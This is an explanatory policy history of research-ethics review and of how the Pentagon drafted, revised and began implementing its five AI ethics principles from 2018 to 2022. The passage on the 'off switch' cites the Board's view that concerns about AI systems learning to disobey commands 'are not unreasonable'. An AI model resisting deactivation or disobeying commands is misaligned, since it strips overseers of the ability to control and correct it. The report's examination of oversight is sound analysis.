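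PERVADE, a $3 million project that the Foundation funded in 2017, has closer ties to the Council because two of its staff, Metcalf and Arvind Narayanan, had signed the Council's letter. But PERVADE's *The Project* traces the idea to a 2016 working group at the summer institute of the Consortium for the Science of Sociotechnical Systems, another network that the Foundation supported. The money came through the Foundation's Cyber-Human Systems programme, according to slides published by ERCIM, a European computing consortium, while the white paper had suggested a special joint call from the computing and social science directorates.

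PERVADE took up questions that the Council had left open, such as how to measure the risk to people in a dataset and how they feel about researchers reusing their data. According to PERVADE's *Computing Research Communities*, in one part of the project the team would examine whether data management plans from the same two directorates dealt with ethics, and interview researchers who had shared their data. The Council had discussed adding ethics to those plans. Metcalf led another part, on informal ethics practices outside the regulations. The Council's ideas could plausibly have carried over through him, but the project's own history does not credit the Council with starting it.

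The slides summarise PERVADE's empirical studies as finding that people's awareness and expectations are "paramount". This supports the Council's view that a dataset's public status is a poor guide to ethics, since people may post something publicly without expecting scientists to study it. The finding does not measure harm, and regulators also lacked such measurements in 2017. The team also made an optional decision support tool that draws on ethnography, the close study of people in their own settings. A talk announcement from the University of Central Florida (UCF) describes how researchers can use the tool to reflect on awareness and power.

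Katie Shilton, who led PERVADE, later helped lead the NSF Institute for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Law & Society. In 2024 the Foundation again asked for advice on research ethics, and Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) described five years of reviewing the ethics of grant proposals at Stanford. The request shows that the Foundation was still interested eight years after the white paper, but it did not commit the Foundation to anything and does not establish that it funded more work on data ethics in 2025 or 2026.

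The Council could produce teaching cases without anyone's permission. It planned to distribute them through journals and the National Online Ethics Center, a library for teachers. It also lists a piece on the ethics of Twitter research at Montana State University's library, which suited its aim of training librarians. The Council's website records publication but not whether teachers used the cases.

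### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The closest match to the Council's idea of tying research funding to ethics is the Ethics and Society Review, which Stanford scholars started around 2020. Researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute must describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how the project's design will reduce those risks. The institute first chooses proposals on scientific merit, then sends them to a panel of professors from fields including anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy. It releases no money until the process is complete.

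At least two panel members read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and can ask a team to respond in writing or meet with the panel. It can recommend against funding as a last resort, but the institute makes the final decision. Unlike a board under the Common Rule, the panel can consider long-range effects on society.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its concerns. One large project proposed AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room and to test them with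 diverse groups of students.

Another team, working on sensors that detect stress at work, made a weaker promise. The researchers had themselves warned that oppressive employers might use the technology to monitor staff, and the panel asked which design features would reduce that risk. After a discussion, the researchers agreed to explain the sensor's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper they published, though this would not bind an employer who later bought such a device.

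The panel eventually supported every proposal. Of the 23 seed projects whose leaders answered a survey, 58% reported that the process had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to go through it again. These figures are encouraging, but they are self-reported, twelve project leaders did not answer, and a few of those interviewed had chosen the grant programme partly because it included the review. One complained that the last round of questions felt like "busy work". In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panel members raised ethical issues the researchers had not mentioned, which is stronger evidence that the panel added something to the researchers' own thinking.

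The design resembles the Council's proposals in pausing a project early for independent review, considering harm to groups and using a grant as leverage. But Bernstein and colleagues said they were inspired by the Microsoft Research Ethics Review Program. They cited Metcalf and Crawford on widening the definition of a human subject, but did not cite the Council's white paper.

### Companies and conferences

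The Microsoft programme began in 2013, before the Council existed, so it cannot be a result of the Council's call for ethics review in industry. The programme may instead have influenced the Council, since danah boyd and Kate Crawford both worked at Microsoft Research. Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that companies were interested in creating panels like Stanford's. They suggested that a company could make review a condition of hiring interns or staff for a project, much as Stanford makes it a condition of a grant. That interest does not show how many companies set up such panels, or that any acted on the Council's advice.

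Large AI conferences now ask reviewers to flag ethical concerns in the papers they read. Metcalf and colleagues thought protocols for peer reviewers and conference committees might be worth developing, but criticised such committees for judging research only after it was finished.

A study of one conference supports the criticism. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,893 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations between 2021 and 2026. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of them for ethics review, and the yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. To see whether the flags changed anything, the team looked for flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later reappeared in public. It found 446 and compared the two versions of each.

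In 217 cases the authors made no visible change related to the ethical concern. In another 153 they mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of possible harms. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for instance by removing identifying details or obtaining consent. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection.

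The sample leaves out papers that the conference accepted and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of review. It is still stronger evidence than Stanford's survey, because the team compared what researchers did instead of asking whether they felt influenced. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, and that conferences review a project's ethics before the authors collect data.

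## How the Pentagon's five AI principles were drafted and adopted, 2018–2020

The Council came out of a government effort to fund data research. The Defense Innovation Board began studying the ethics of AI in 2018, after a protest at one of the Pentagon's suppliers.

### Project Maven and the request of 2018

Project Maven was an early Pentagon programme that used algorithms to interpret aerial images from conflict zones. Google worked on it and at first kept its role secret, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. Klare (2019) wrote in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* that the programme aimed to identify suspected militants, possibly so that drones could kill them. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition asking the company to stop working on the project. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract and promised never to develop AI for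 weapons or for other technology whose main purpose is to injure people.

Klare traces the ethics project directly to this revolt. James Mattis, then Secretary of Defense, asked the Board for recommendations. In Klare's account, Pentagon leaders knew they would need Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more resistance like this. They were also responding to activists who wanted a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Klare himself took part in the Board's expert consultations and was a fellow of the Arms Control Association, which submitted a statement to the Board.

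Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan played down the protest. He had run Project Maven and now directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's lead office for putting AI to military use. In February 2020 he told reporters that the department would have written principles "regardless of the angst in the tech industry", which he called "a little hyped". But he also said, consistent with Klare's account, that if the Pentagon had had the principles when it launched Maven, and had been open about the work, "maybe we would have a different outcome".

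The principles probably would not have kept Google on the project. The petitioners wanted the company to stop working on Maven, and the principles allow the use of AI in combat. Openness might have helped more, but none of the five principles requires the Pentagon to tell the public or a supplier's staff what a system is for.

The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* gives other reasons for the project. One was to repair the Pentagon's ties with universities and companies, which had weakened over thirty years. Another was the defense authorization act for 2019, which required the official in charge of the Pentagon's AI work to help develop "ethical, legal and other policies" for using AI in operations. The act cannot be the whole explanation, since the department made its request in July 2018, a month before the act became law.

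### Technology executives on the Board

Twelve voting members took part in the meeting that approved the principles, five of them by telephone, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). The chair, Eric Schmidt, had been chief executive of Google. Inside Defense reported that he was still a technical adviser to its parent company, Alphabet, when the Pentagon adopted the principles. Among the other members, Milo Medin worked for Google and Kurt DelBene for Microsoft.

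At least five members came from universities: the roboticist Daniela Rus, the engineers Missy Cummings and Richard Murray, the psychologist Adam Grant, and Michael McQuade, Carnegie Mellon University's vice president for research, who presented the principles to the Board. The others were the computer scientist Danny Hillis, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the aerospace executive Mark Sirangelo, and Jennifer Pahlka, the founder of Code for America, a non-profit that improves government technology.

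An adviser whose employer sells to the Pentagon, or hopes to, has a clear conflict of interest, with a reason to prefer wording that suppliers can easily meet. Principles that reassure engineers also make defence contracts easier to staff. Microsoft won a $10 billion Pentagon contract for cloud computing in October 2019, the month of the Board's vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military adopts new ethics principles for using AI in war* (2020).

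The Board also had a stake in the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Schmidt said it had played "a little bit of a role in suggesting and promoting" the centre, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*. The Board then recommended that the centre check whether the department was carrying out the principles properly.

The Board defended its role by arguing that it was well placed to combine business, academic and non-profit views with knowledge of defence. Shanahan reported that some of the biggest technology companies "unanimously praised" its work. Their praise could mean that the principles were well drafted, or that they required little of suppliers. The same companies told the Pentagon's team that nobody had got very far in putting AI ethics into practice, so the Board had no obviously better industry standard to copy.

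The minutes do not show whether members with ties to industry loosened the text. They record one real argument over the principles, about an off switch for AI systems. They name Schmidt and Medin among the participants but do not record who argued for what.

### Fifteen months of drafting

Schmidt gave the project to the Board's science and technology subcommittee, whose members wrote the text with Heather Roff, an outside scholar the government had attached to the Board for this purpose. She and other members and staff first surveyed the AI principles that other organisations had published. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* states that many of these raised more questions than they answered about the limits on using AI, and critics soon said the same of the Board's own list.

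The Board planned three rounds of consultation, each with a closed session for invited experts and an open one for the public. The first was at Harvard on January 22, 2019, during a shutdown of the federal government. The Federal Register's office had closed and could not publish the notice required to ensure public access, so the Board cancelled the open session and held only the closed one.

The other two rounds went as planned. At Carnegie Mellon, the experts met on March 13 and the public session followed the next day. At Stanford, the public session was on April 25, and so many experts wanted to attend the expert session on April 26 that the Board split them into two groups. The Board published transcripts of both public sessions.

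The invited experts included retired General John Allen, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a policy adviser from the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark came from OpenAI, which they later left to help found Anthropic. Edward Felten, a member of the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, also took part, as did Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, and the law professor Rebecca Crootof. Suchman and Crootof both commented on the result in the press. The Board published the participants' names, except those of several people who asked it not to, and warned that taking part did not mean endorsing the principles.

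Members of the public sent in almost 200 pages of comments. One came from Eliahu Niewood of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the government. In *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board's Project on AI Principles*, Niewood (2019) argued that AI does not fundamentally change how the armed forces use advanced weapons. Many existing weapons already choose their own aimpoints or home in on a target within set limits, and many air-to-air missiles find their targets only after launch. Besides submitting this comment, MITRE belonged to the project's working group and gave the Board practical support.

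The Arms Control Association wanted much more, asking the Board to ensure human control over all weapon systems and to have autonomous systems shut down automatically if they lost contact with their operators. The Board held that existing law and ethics already cover new weapons, but that AI's "unique characteristics and fragilities" call for something extra.

People inside the government had the most opportunities to shape the text. From August 2018, a working group drawn from about 25 organisations met thirteen times, roughly once a month. It included all the armed services, several groups of Pentagon lawyers and officials from partner countries. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians "cross-examined" the draft. The Board also held a classified "red team" session, which looked for weaknesses in the principles, and a tabletop exercise, which tested them on realistic scenarios.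 According to the U.S. Department of Defense (2019), people from the intelligence agencies and universities joined these exercises.

The Board said that the senior officers had pointed out operational problems the principles might make worse, and that their comments helped it preserve ethical use "without compromising mission effectiveness". Its account of the process does not list what it changed as a result. The comments the public made to the Board at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford are publicly available, but the officers' comments are not. Some secrecy was unavoidable, because the red team worked with current intelligence about military AI. There was less reason to keep the officers' objections to the wording secret, since the wording was always going to be public.

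The Board voted on October 31, 2019, in an auditorium at Georgetown University. According to the minutes, 335 people had registered to attend and 142 watched online. The agenda allowed half an hour for the AI principles, between a revised recommendation on software purchasing and a preview of work on biotechnology. The discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'", and technical difficulties made it hard to conduct. All the members then voted in favour.

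The Board heard from the public only after the vote. Speakers had up to two minutes each, and members were not allowed to reply. One person asked how to avoid racial bias in facial recognition, and a colonel asked what makes AI different. Much of the rest was about other matters, such as veterans' mental health and the withdrawal from Syria.

### The two versions of the principles

The Defense Department changed all five principles before adopting them. The table gives the operative wording of each, with the Board's text beside the official text from the department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

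| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Defense Department, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings should exercise appropriate levels of judgment and remain responsible" for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI systems, and for their "outcomes" | "DoD personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care", and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI capabilities |
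| Equitable | The department "should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias" in combat or non-combat systems, where that bias "would inadvertently cause harm to persons" | The department "will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities" |
| Traceable | AI engineering "should be sufficiently advanced" for "technical experts" to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, including "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation | The department will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel" have "an appropriate understanding" of the same matters, again with "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation |
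| Reliable | Systems should have "an explicit, well-defined domain of use", with testing of their "safety, security, and robustness" within that domain throughout their lives | Capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing of their "safety, security, and effectiveness" within those uses throughout their lives |
| Governable | Systems should be able to "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption", and allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if they show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Capabilities will be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" |

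The department thanked the Board in its press release but did not explain the changes, so the effect of each one is open to interpretation. No law required an explanation, whereas in the 1970s the health secretary had to give reasons when he rejected the National Commission's advice.

The department changed "should" to "will" throughout the list. The Board could only advise, so it had presented its principles as a goal that the department should set itself. The department strengthened them by writing "will", which made them its own commitment. It also replaced "systems" with "capabilities". The Board had defined an AI system as any system with an AI component, but the press release does not define a capability.

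The department narrowed the "responsible" principle by replacing "human beings", which includes engineers at a private supplier, with "DoD personnel", which more naturally means the department's own staff. The Board had been particularly worried about suppliers. It noted in its supporting document that the government protects some of them against claims from people harmed by their products, which may encourage them to take more risks. The new wording has the advantage of specifying people who can receive orders and face discipline. The department also added "care" and dropped "outcomes". An officer who followed every procedure but struck the wrong building could argue that the adopted principle covers only the use of the system, though a commander could reasonably answer that responsibility for using a weapon includes responsibility for what it hits.

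The department changed the Board's "avoid" to "minimize", which is a weaker verb, but it also widened the principle's scope. An official who has to minimize bias can accept whatever remains after a reasonable effort, rather than trying to have none. But the Board had asked only for "deliberate steps", and only against bias that would harm people, while the department's version covers all unintended bias. The new wording may also be more realistic, since the Board's own supporting document says that every system carries some bias from the choice of data, measures and algorithms.

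The new text on traceability is easier to check. The Board's version described the state of AI engineering as a whole, and an auditor would struggle to say whether a profession was "sufficiently advanced". The new text applies to how the department develops and deploys AI, so an auditor can ask who understood a particular system. "Relevant personnel" can include commanders and operators as well as technical experts. But the department decides who is relevant, and the text no longer requires that any of them be an expert.

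The reliability principle lost more, because the department replaced "domain of use" with "uses" and "robustness" with "effectiveness". A domain of use includes the conditions in which a system works, which a use may leave out. For example, testers of a hypothetical program that finds lorries in desert video might think only of the task and not check whether the program works in a forest. Robustness means coping with unfamiliar or hostile conditions. A system can be effective in ordinary tests and still fail when the enemy puts netting over the lorries. The adopted text keeps the word "security", which covers some of the same problems. But the Board's supporting document discusses at length systems that meet conditions unlike those in their training, and the department dropped the two terms that referred most directly to such conditions.

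### The off switch

The passage on disengaging a system changed twice. According to Klare, the Board's draft required an ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behaved in unintended ways. Some members thought this left too much to chance, so the Board added "human or automated" at the last minute. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reported that, in the discussion, Hillis drew on his experience of building AI systems.

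The department then removed the added words, which left its version closer to the draft that had worried those members than to the text they approved. It also dropped "escalatory", a word that Klare thought especially important to arms control advocates because machines could escalate a crisis between nuclear powers. The shorter text logically still covers unintended escalation as "unintended behavior", but it doesn't prompt an engineer to think about a crisis or about whether a person should be able to intervene.

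Even the Board's version did not guarantee that a person could always stop a machine, because the phrase "human or automated" lets a designer choose an automatic cut-out instead. In a footnote, the Board said it had considered whether people should be able to disable every AI system completely. It decided against requiring this because the armed forces already use non-AI weapons that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, and a stricter standard for AI "could constrain the Department". It added that concerns about systems learning to disobey commands "are not unreasonable".

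This reasoning is consistent as far as it goes, since simple software does not make a torpedo that nobody can recall any safer. It is less persuasive for a system that keeps learning after deployment, because nobody has tested the exact version in use. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) began its report on the vote by saying that the Pentagon "can and must ensure that humans retain control" of military AI. That is a fair account of the Board's general aim, but it overstates the principle itself.

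### Why "equitable", and what "appropriate" leaves open

Computer scientists usually call the aim of the second principle "fairness". The Board avoided the word because of a Pentagon saying that fights should not be fair. The armed forces seek an unfair advantage to deter enemies from starting a fight, and a promise of fair AI could have sounded like a promise to give up that advantage.

The Board expected this principle to matter more outside combat, since the department already intends to harm its enemies where that is legal and ethical. Its main example was that a program that learned from past promotions could repeat old prejudices and hold back the people it was supposed to help. The Board cited Amazon, which had abandoned an experimental recruiting program because it favoured men, and a court case over an automated formula that Idaho used to allocate disability benefits. It wanted the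 department to protect staff members' privacy and give them a way to dispute a program's judgment of them, but neither safeguard appears in either version of the principle.

Klare read the principle differently, as a response to rebel Google workers' concerns about bias in AI that identifies targets. Both versions cover combat, but they address only unintended bias. The Board wanted some bias to be deliberate, with a targeting system "appropriately biased" towards enemy combatants and away from civilians. The principle therefore covers mistakes in telling combatants from civilians, but does not cover whom the military chooses to treat as an enemy.

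The phrase "appropriate levels of judgment" predates the Board. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, has required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Journalists often overstate what the directive requires. The Los Angeles Times, for instance, wrote that it requires humans to be in control of automated weapons.

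American diplomats defended the phrase at United Nations talks in 2016, and the Board quoted their statement at length. They said that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, because the right level depends on what the weapon does, how the operator interacts with it, whether civilians are nearby, how quickly conditions may change and what the mission is. They also wanted a standard that would still apply as new technology was invented.

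These are sensible things to consider, but the phrase leaves open how to weigh them and who decides. Suppose a commander releases a hundred drones programmed to attack any radar in a certain valley for the next two hours. She exercises judgment once, before the drones find anything. An operator who approves each strike exercises much more. Either amount could be "appropriate", and someone who thought the commander had exercised too little could not prove it from the principle.

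The supporting document partly fills this gap. In it, the Defense Innovation Board compared responsible use to informed consent. A commander needs training, an awareness of the situation and enough information about how the system behaves. People must have a real choice about whether to use force, how much to use and when to back down. Because machines may react to each other too fast for diplomacy, the Board suggested built-in limits, like the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices hit a set threshold. But it also accepted that humans cannot be "in the loop" all the time because of the number of interactions, the time and the cost. The five adopted principles include none of this explanation.

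The principles also do not forbid any particular use of AI. They set conditions for all uses, whereas Google's pledge after Project Maven had ruled out a kind of work. Another of the Board's footnotes mentions a proposal by two scholars to give AI a role in commanding American nuclear weapons. Shanahan and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, had said publicly that they personally opposed deploying such a system. The Board reported their opinion but did not make it a recommendation.

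### The Board's recommendations for implementation

The Defense Innovation Board made twelve recommendations for carrying out the principles, and expected them to be useful whatever exact wording the department adopted.

| Recommendation | Who should act |
|---|---|
| Make the principles official and lasting | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, by advising the Secretary |
| Set up a senior AI steering committee for the whole department | Deputy Secretary |
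| Develop AI engineering as a discipline | Research and engineering office; the services' laboratories |
| Train staff in AI, from recruits to senior leaders | Every service, command and agency |
| Study how AI affects deterrence, escalation and strategic stability | Policy office; Office of Net Assessment |
| Fund research on making AI results reproducible | Research and engineering office |
| Define benchmarks for reliability, including comparisons with people | Research and engineering office |
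| Improve methods for testing AI | Office of Developmental Test and Evaluation |
| Sort the department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| Assess whether the department is carrying out the principles properly | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| Fund university research on AI safety, security and robustness | Research and engineering office; the services' research offices |
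| Hold a yearly conference on the same subjects, with outside speakers | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |

Each of these recommendations is addressed to someone with a budget and staff, unlike most of the Council's. The Board could do this because it was advising a single hierarchy. But it set no deadlines and proposed no penalties for inaction.

Sorting uses by risk may be the most valuable item, because the same principles apply to a repair schedule and a missile. The Board wanted the department to adopt mature technology quickly where little could go wrong, and to examine a system more closely if it was immature or could do serious damage. Without such a scheme, officials would have to test every system to the same standard, which would be either too strict for office software or too lax for weapons.

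The arrangements for oversight are weaker. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would judge the department's compliance while also leading its drive to use more AI. Klare (2020) reported in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* that the Trump administration's next budget request included $800 million for the centre and Project Maven. The Board linked the centre's assessment to a review that Congress had already required in the 2019 defense authorization act, which gave the assessment some connection to law. The Board did not propose an independent reviewer, and its recommendations involve outsiders mainly through research and the conference.

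### What force the adopting memorandum had

Mark Esper, by then Secretary of Defense, adopted the principles in February 2020. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021) dates the adoption to February 21, three days before it became public. Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, said Esper had directed him to formally adopt the principles, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*.

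By signing, Esper made the Board's advice internal policy, which a later Secretary could withdraw and outsiders could not enforce. The 2019 defense authorization act required work on ethical policies for AI but let the department decide their content, so the Pentagon had no legal duty to keep these principles.

Suppliers were under even less obligation to follow the principles. Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) reported that Shanahan wanted to put "non-obligatory language in contracts", asking companies how they planned to follow the principles. "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it," he said. A binding clause would have given the principles legal force immediately, but at this stage the department chose only to begin discussing them with companies.

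Officials made one firm promise, that the department would not field systems that failed to meet the principles. But they acknowledged that they still had to define responsible AI and decide who would be responsible at each stage, from writing software to fielding it. Until they did, nobody could reliably say whether a system met the principles. Deasy described signing the memorandum as the first step and communication as the second. A subgroup of the department's AI steering group would write detailed guidance, including on procurement and training. Shanahan had chosen a woman to lead the work but would not tell reporters her name.

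He also said that the department might have to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The directive would have been a more durable place for some of the principles, but only those that concern weapons. The Board had been careful to distinguish AI from autonomy. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI, and much military AI sorts documents or predicts when an aircraft will need repair.

### First reactions

The Board's proposal had a fairly warm reception in 2019. CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) called it a milestone worth celebrating, but warned that the principles would have an effect only with strong leadership, support from senior officers and more technical experts in the department. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* noted that the recommendations were not binding and predicted that the Pentagon would act on many of them,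 which proved correct for the five principles. Klare thought the Board had taken a middle course, opening the way for more military AI while trying to reassure sceptics.

Criticism grew sharper when the Pentagon adopted the principles. Suchman told the Los Angeles Times she worried they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", meaning that they would make the Pentagon look ethical without restraining it. She pointed to "appropriate" as a word open to many interpretations. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) made a similar criticism and said the text had little detail about the battlefield. At the press briefing, a reporter from Breaking Defense told officials the principles were "awfully vague".

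Shanahan replied that the breadth was deliberate. "Tech adapts, tech evolves," he said, and the department did not want to put "handcuffs" on itself. This is a good reason to avoid rules about particular algorithms, which may be obsolete in two years, but a poor reason to avoid restricting particular uses. A rule that a person must approve every strike, or that AI may never launch a nuclear weapon, would mean the same thing however the technology changed. One can argue against such rules on military grounds, as the Board comes close to doing in its footnote about the off switch.

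His better answer to the charge that the principles were only for show was that the department had barely begun. He said the Board's fifteen months of study had been "the easy part" and the hard part would be working out where each principle applied as a system moved from data collection to testing and use. Although technology companies often put speed first, he promised that the Pentagon would move as fast as it could while abiding by the principles, a promise nobody could check in February 2020.

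Crootof took a position between the two. She called the principles a good first step, but said the military would have to show that it could critically evaluate the cybersecurity risks and the huge stores of data its AI relied on. She also hoped the principles would help establish international norms, because other countries would take the subject more seriously if the United States appeared to. Schmidt and Shanahan spoke more confidently about American leadership. Schmidt said Esper's decision showed "countries around the world" that the United States was committed to ethics. Shanahan told reporters he did not believe China and Russia were having any similar conversation, but Breaking Defense quoted no evidence from him. *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics* (Lopez, 2020), the department's own news story, also reported Shanahan's prediction that the country that successfully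 put AI principles into practice would lead in AI for many years.

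## Turning the principles into procedures, 2020–2024

Shanahan's own office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was the first to take on what he had called the hard part. The Pentagon had created the centre in June 2018, and the department's first AI strategy followed eight months later. According to RSIS (2022), a school of international studies in Singapore, the strategy already promised "human-centered" AI and American leadership in using it responsibly. After February 2020 the centre had five principles to support that promise, but it still had to work out how to apply them.

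The centre began with a training pilot called Responsible AI Champions, which later became the basis for teaching officials from across the department. This was a sensible start because project managers had to know the principles before they could apply them, but the training created no duty to apply them. If someone who had taken the course raised the question of bias at a meeting, no rule required her colleagues to discuss it.

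### The May 2021 memorandum

Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, set out a department-wide approach on May 26, 2021. Her U.S. Department of Defense memorandum went to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the commanders of American forces around the world and the heads of defence agencies. She reaffirmed the five principles and applied them to AI "of any scale", for both "warfighting and business applications". She then added six "foundational tenets":

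| Tenet | What Hicks wanted |
|---|---|
| Governance | Oversight and accountability in each part of the department, with incentives to adopt Responsible AI |
| Warfighter trust | Training, and testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools and guidance for managing risk for as long as the department develops, buys and uses a product |
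| Requirements validation | Responsible AI in the formal requirements for new systems |
| Ecosystem | Cooperation with other agencies, universities, companies and allies |
| Workforce | Recruiting, training and keeping people who understand Responsible AI |

The principles describe how AI and its users should behave, and the tenets identify the parts of the Defense Department that would have to change to put them into practice. Requirements validation was probably the tenet with the most potential effect. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council approves what new military systems must be able to do. If the council required a program to warn its operator when its confidence was low, engineers would have to build the warning and testers would have to check it.

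Hicks also set deadlines, which the Board had not done. The services and about a dozen Pentagon offices, including the lawyers and the inspector general, had 14 days to name representatives to a Responsible AI Working Council. The representatives had to be colonels, navy captains or civilians of similar rank. The council had to give her a draft plan after 90 days, advice on purchasing after 120 and a final plan after 150, on October 23, 2021. The final plan came out in June 2022, about eight months late.

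The memorandum set no penalty for acting late or ignoring it, though an office that did nothing would have had to explain itself if Hicks asked. It made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center responsible for coordinating the work, assessing progress and reporting on it.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines for contractors

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office separate from the Defense Innovation Board, had started earlier, on a smaller scale. The unit pays commercial companies to build prototypes for the armed forces. In March 2020, weeks after Esper adopted the principles, it set out to apply them to its own AI projects. On November 15, 2021, it published guidelines it had written with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2021).

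Jared Dunnmon, the unit's technical director for AI, told Federal News Network there was a "wide gap" between stating principles and acting on them. The guidelines were for the unit's own programmes, though he hoped other offices would use them. Vergun, in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, quoted him as saying the guidelines would help build in "fairness", a word the Board had deliberately avoided.

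The company, its military customer and the unit's programme manager answer questions on worksheets during planning, development and deployment. They define the task, choose a measure of success and record how well the existing method performs, as a baseline for judging whether the AI is an improvement. They also consider who might be harmed and how, and plan for audits. VentureBeat noted that the guidelines do not mention autonomous weapons, and that Bryce Goodman, who co-wrote the guidelines, did not regard them as a cure-all.

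Eleven companies tried the guidelines in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* reports that some were confused about whether the guidelines were law. The unit explained that they were programme recommendations, though a contract could require a company to complete the worksheets to the unit's satisfaction. A company that refused might then breach its contract. Such a requirement was firmer than the "non-obligatory language" that Shanahan had proposed in 2020.

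However, the company only had to report its problems. According to the unit, a successful process "does not mean that issues have been resolved", only that people have raised and documented them. The unit wanted companies to admit weaknesses without fearing for their contracts, and with good reason, since a company that expects punishment for every flaw it reports will report fewer. The drawback is that a customer may receive a system with flaws that have been documented but not fixed.

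The unit estimated that each worksheet would take two to six hours, or longer for a risky project. Some companies at first gave answers too short to judge. One did not want to reveal how it checked for unintended bias because it thought this would expose its algorithm to competitors. The unit resolved the concern by promising confidentiality and asking for a description of the company's measurements instead of its source code.

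Monitoring after deployment went worse. In many cases the department lacked both the staff and the tools to monitor a system's performance, so it relied on the vendor. Military customers rarely budgeted for monitoring. Nearly three years after the department had promised "auditable" methods and testing across the "entire life-cycle", the unit did not know of anyone in the defence establishment who had ever audited an AI system already in use.

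The unit also found no systematic way to decide which projects needed the most scrutiny, though the Board had recommended one in 2019. The unit could manage without one because it had few projects and its own experts on technology and ethics. Most Pentagon offices had no such experts, and the unit warned that even its deliberately light process took considerable staff time.

The unit observed that companies that understood Responsible AI also tended to perform better overall, and it suggested using that understanding to choose between bidders. This observation could have made the guidelines attractive to people with no interest in ethics. But it is a weak basis for a general rule, because there were only eleven companies and the unit itself judged both their understanding and their performance.

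### The 2022 plan and its 64 lines of effort

The Working Council's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* divided the six tenets into 64 lines of effort, each assigned to one or more offices. These tasks would produce tools, guidance, or training. The council aimed to build the principles into every stage of an AI system's life.

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center closed in 2022, and the new Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) took over the programme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that the CDAO would write policy and guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies would carry out most of the work and find the people and resources for it themselves. One of the first tasks the services and agencies finished was naming officials to lead on Responsible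 AI.

This division of labour made sense because the Navy knows more about its ships than a central office does. But it also let each service decide how much of its budget the work deserved. CDAO officials could remind a service of an unfinished task, but they could not take money from its other programmes to get it done. GAO's auditors later examined how much of the plan the department had completed.

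CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* judged that the five principles were "not quite sufficient" for carrying out Responsible AI from development through purchasing to operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wanted standard definitions of the terms. If the Army and the Air Force mean different things by "reliable", a test that satisfies one will be of little use to the other.

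### The Responsible AI Toolkit

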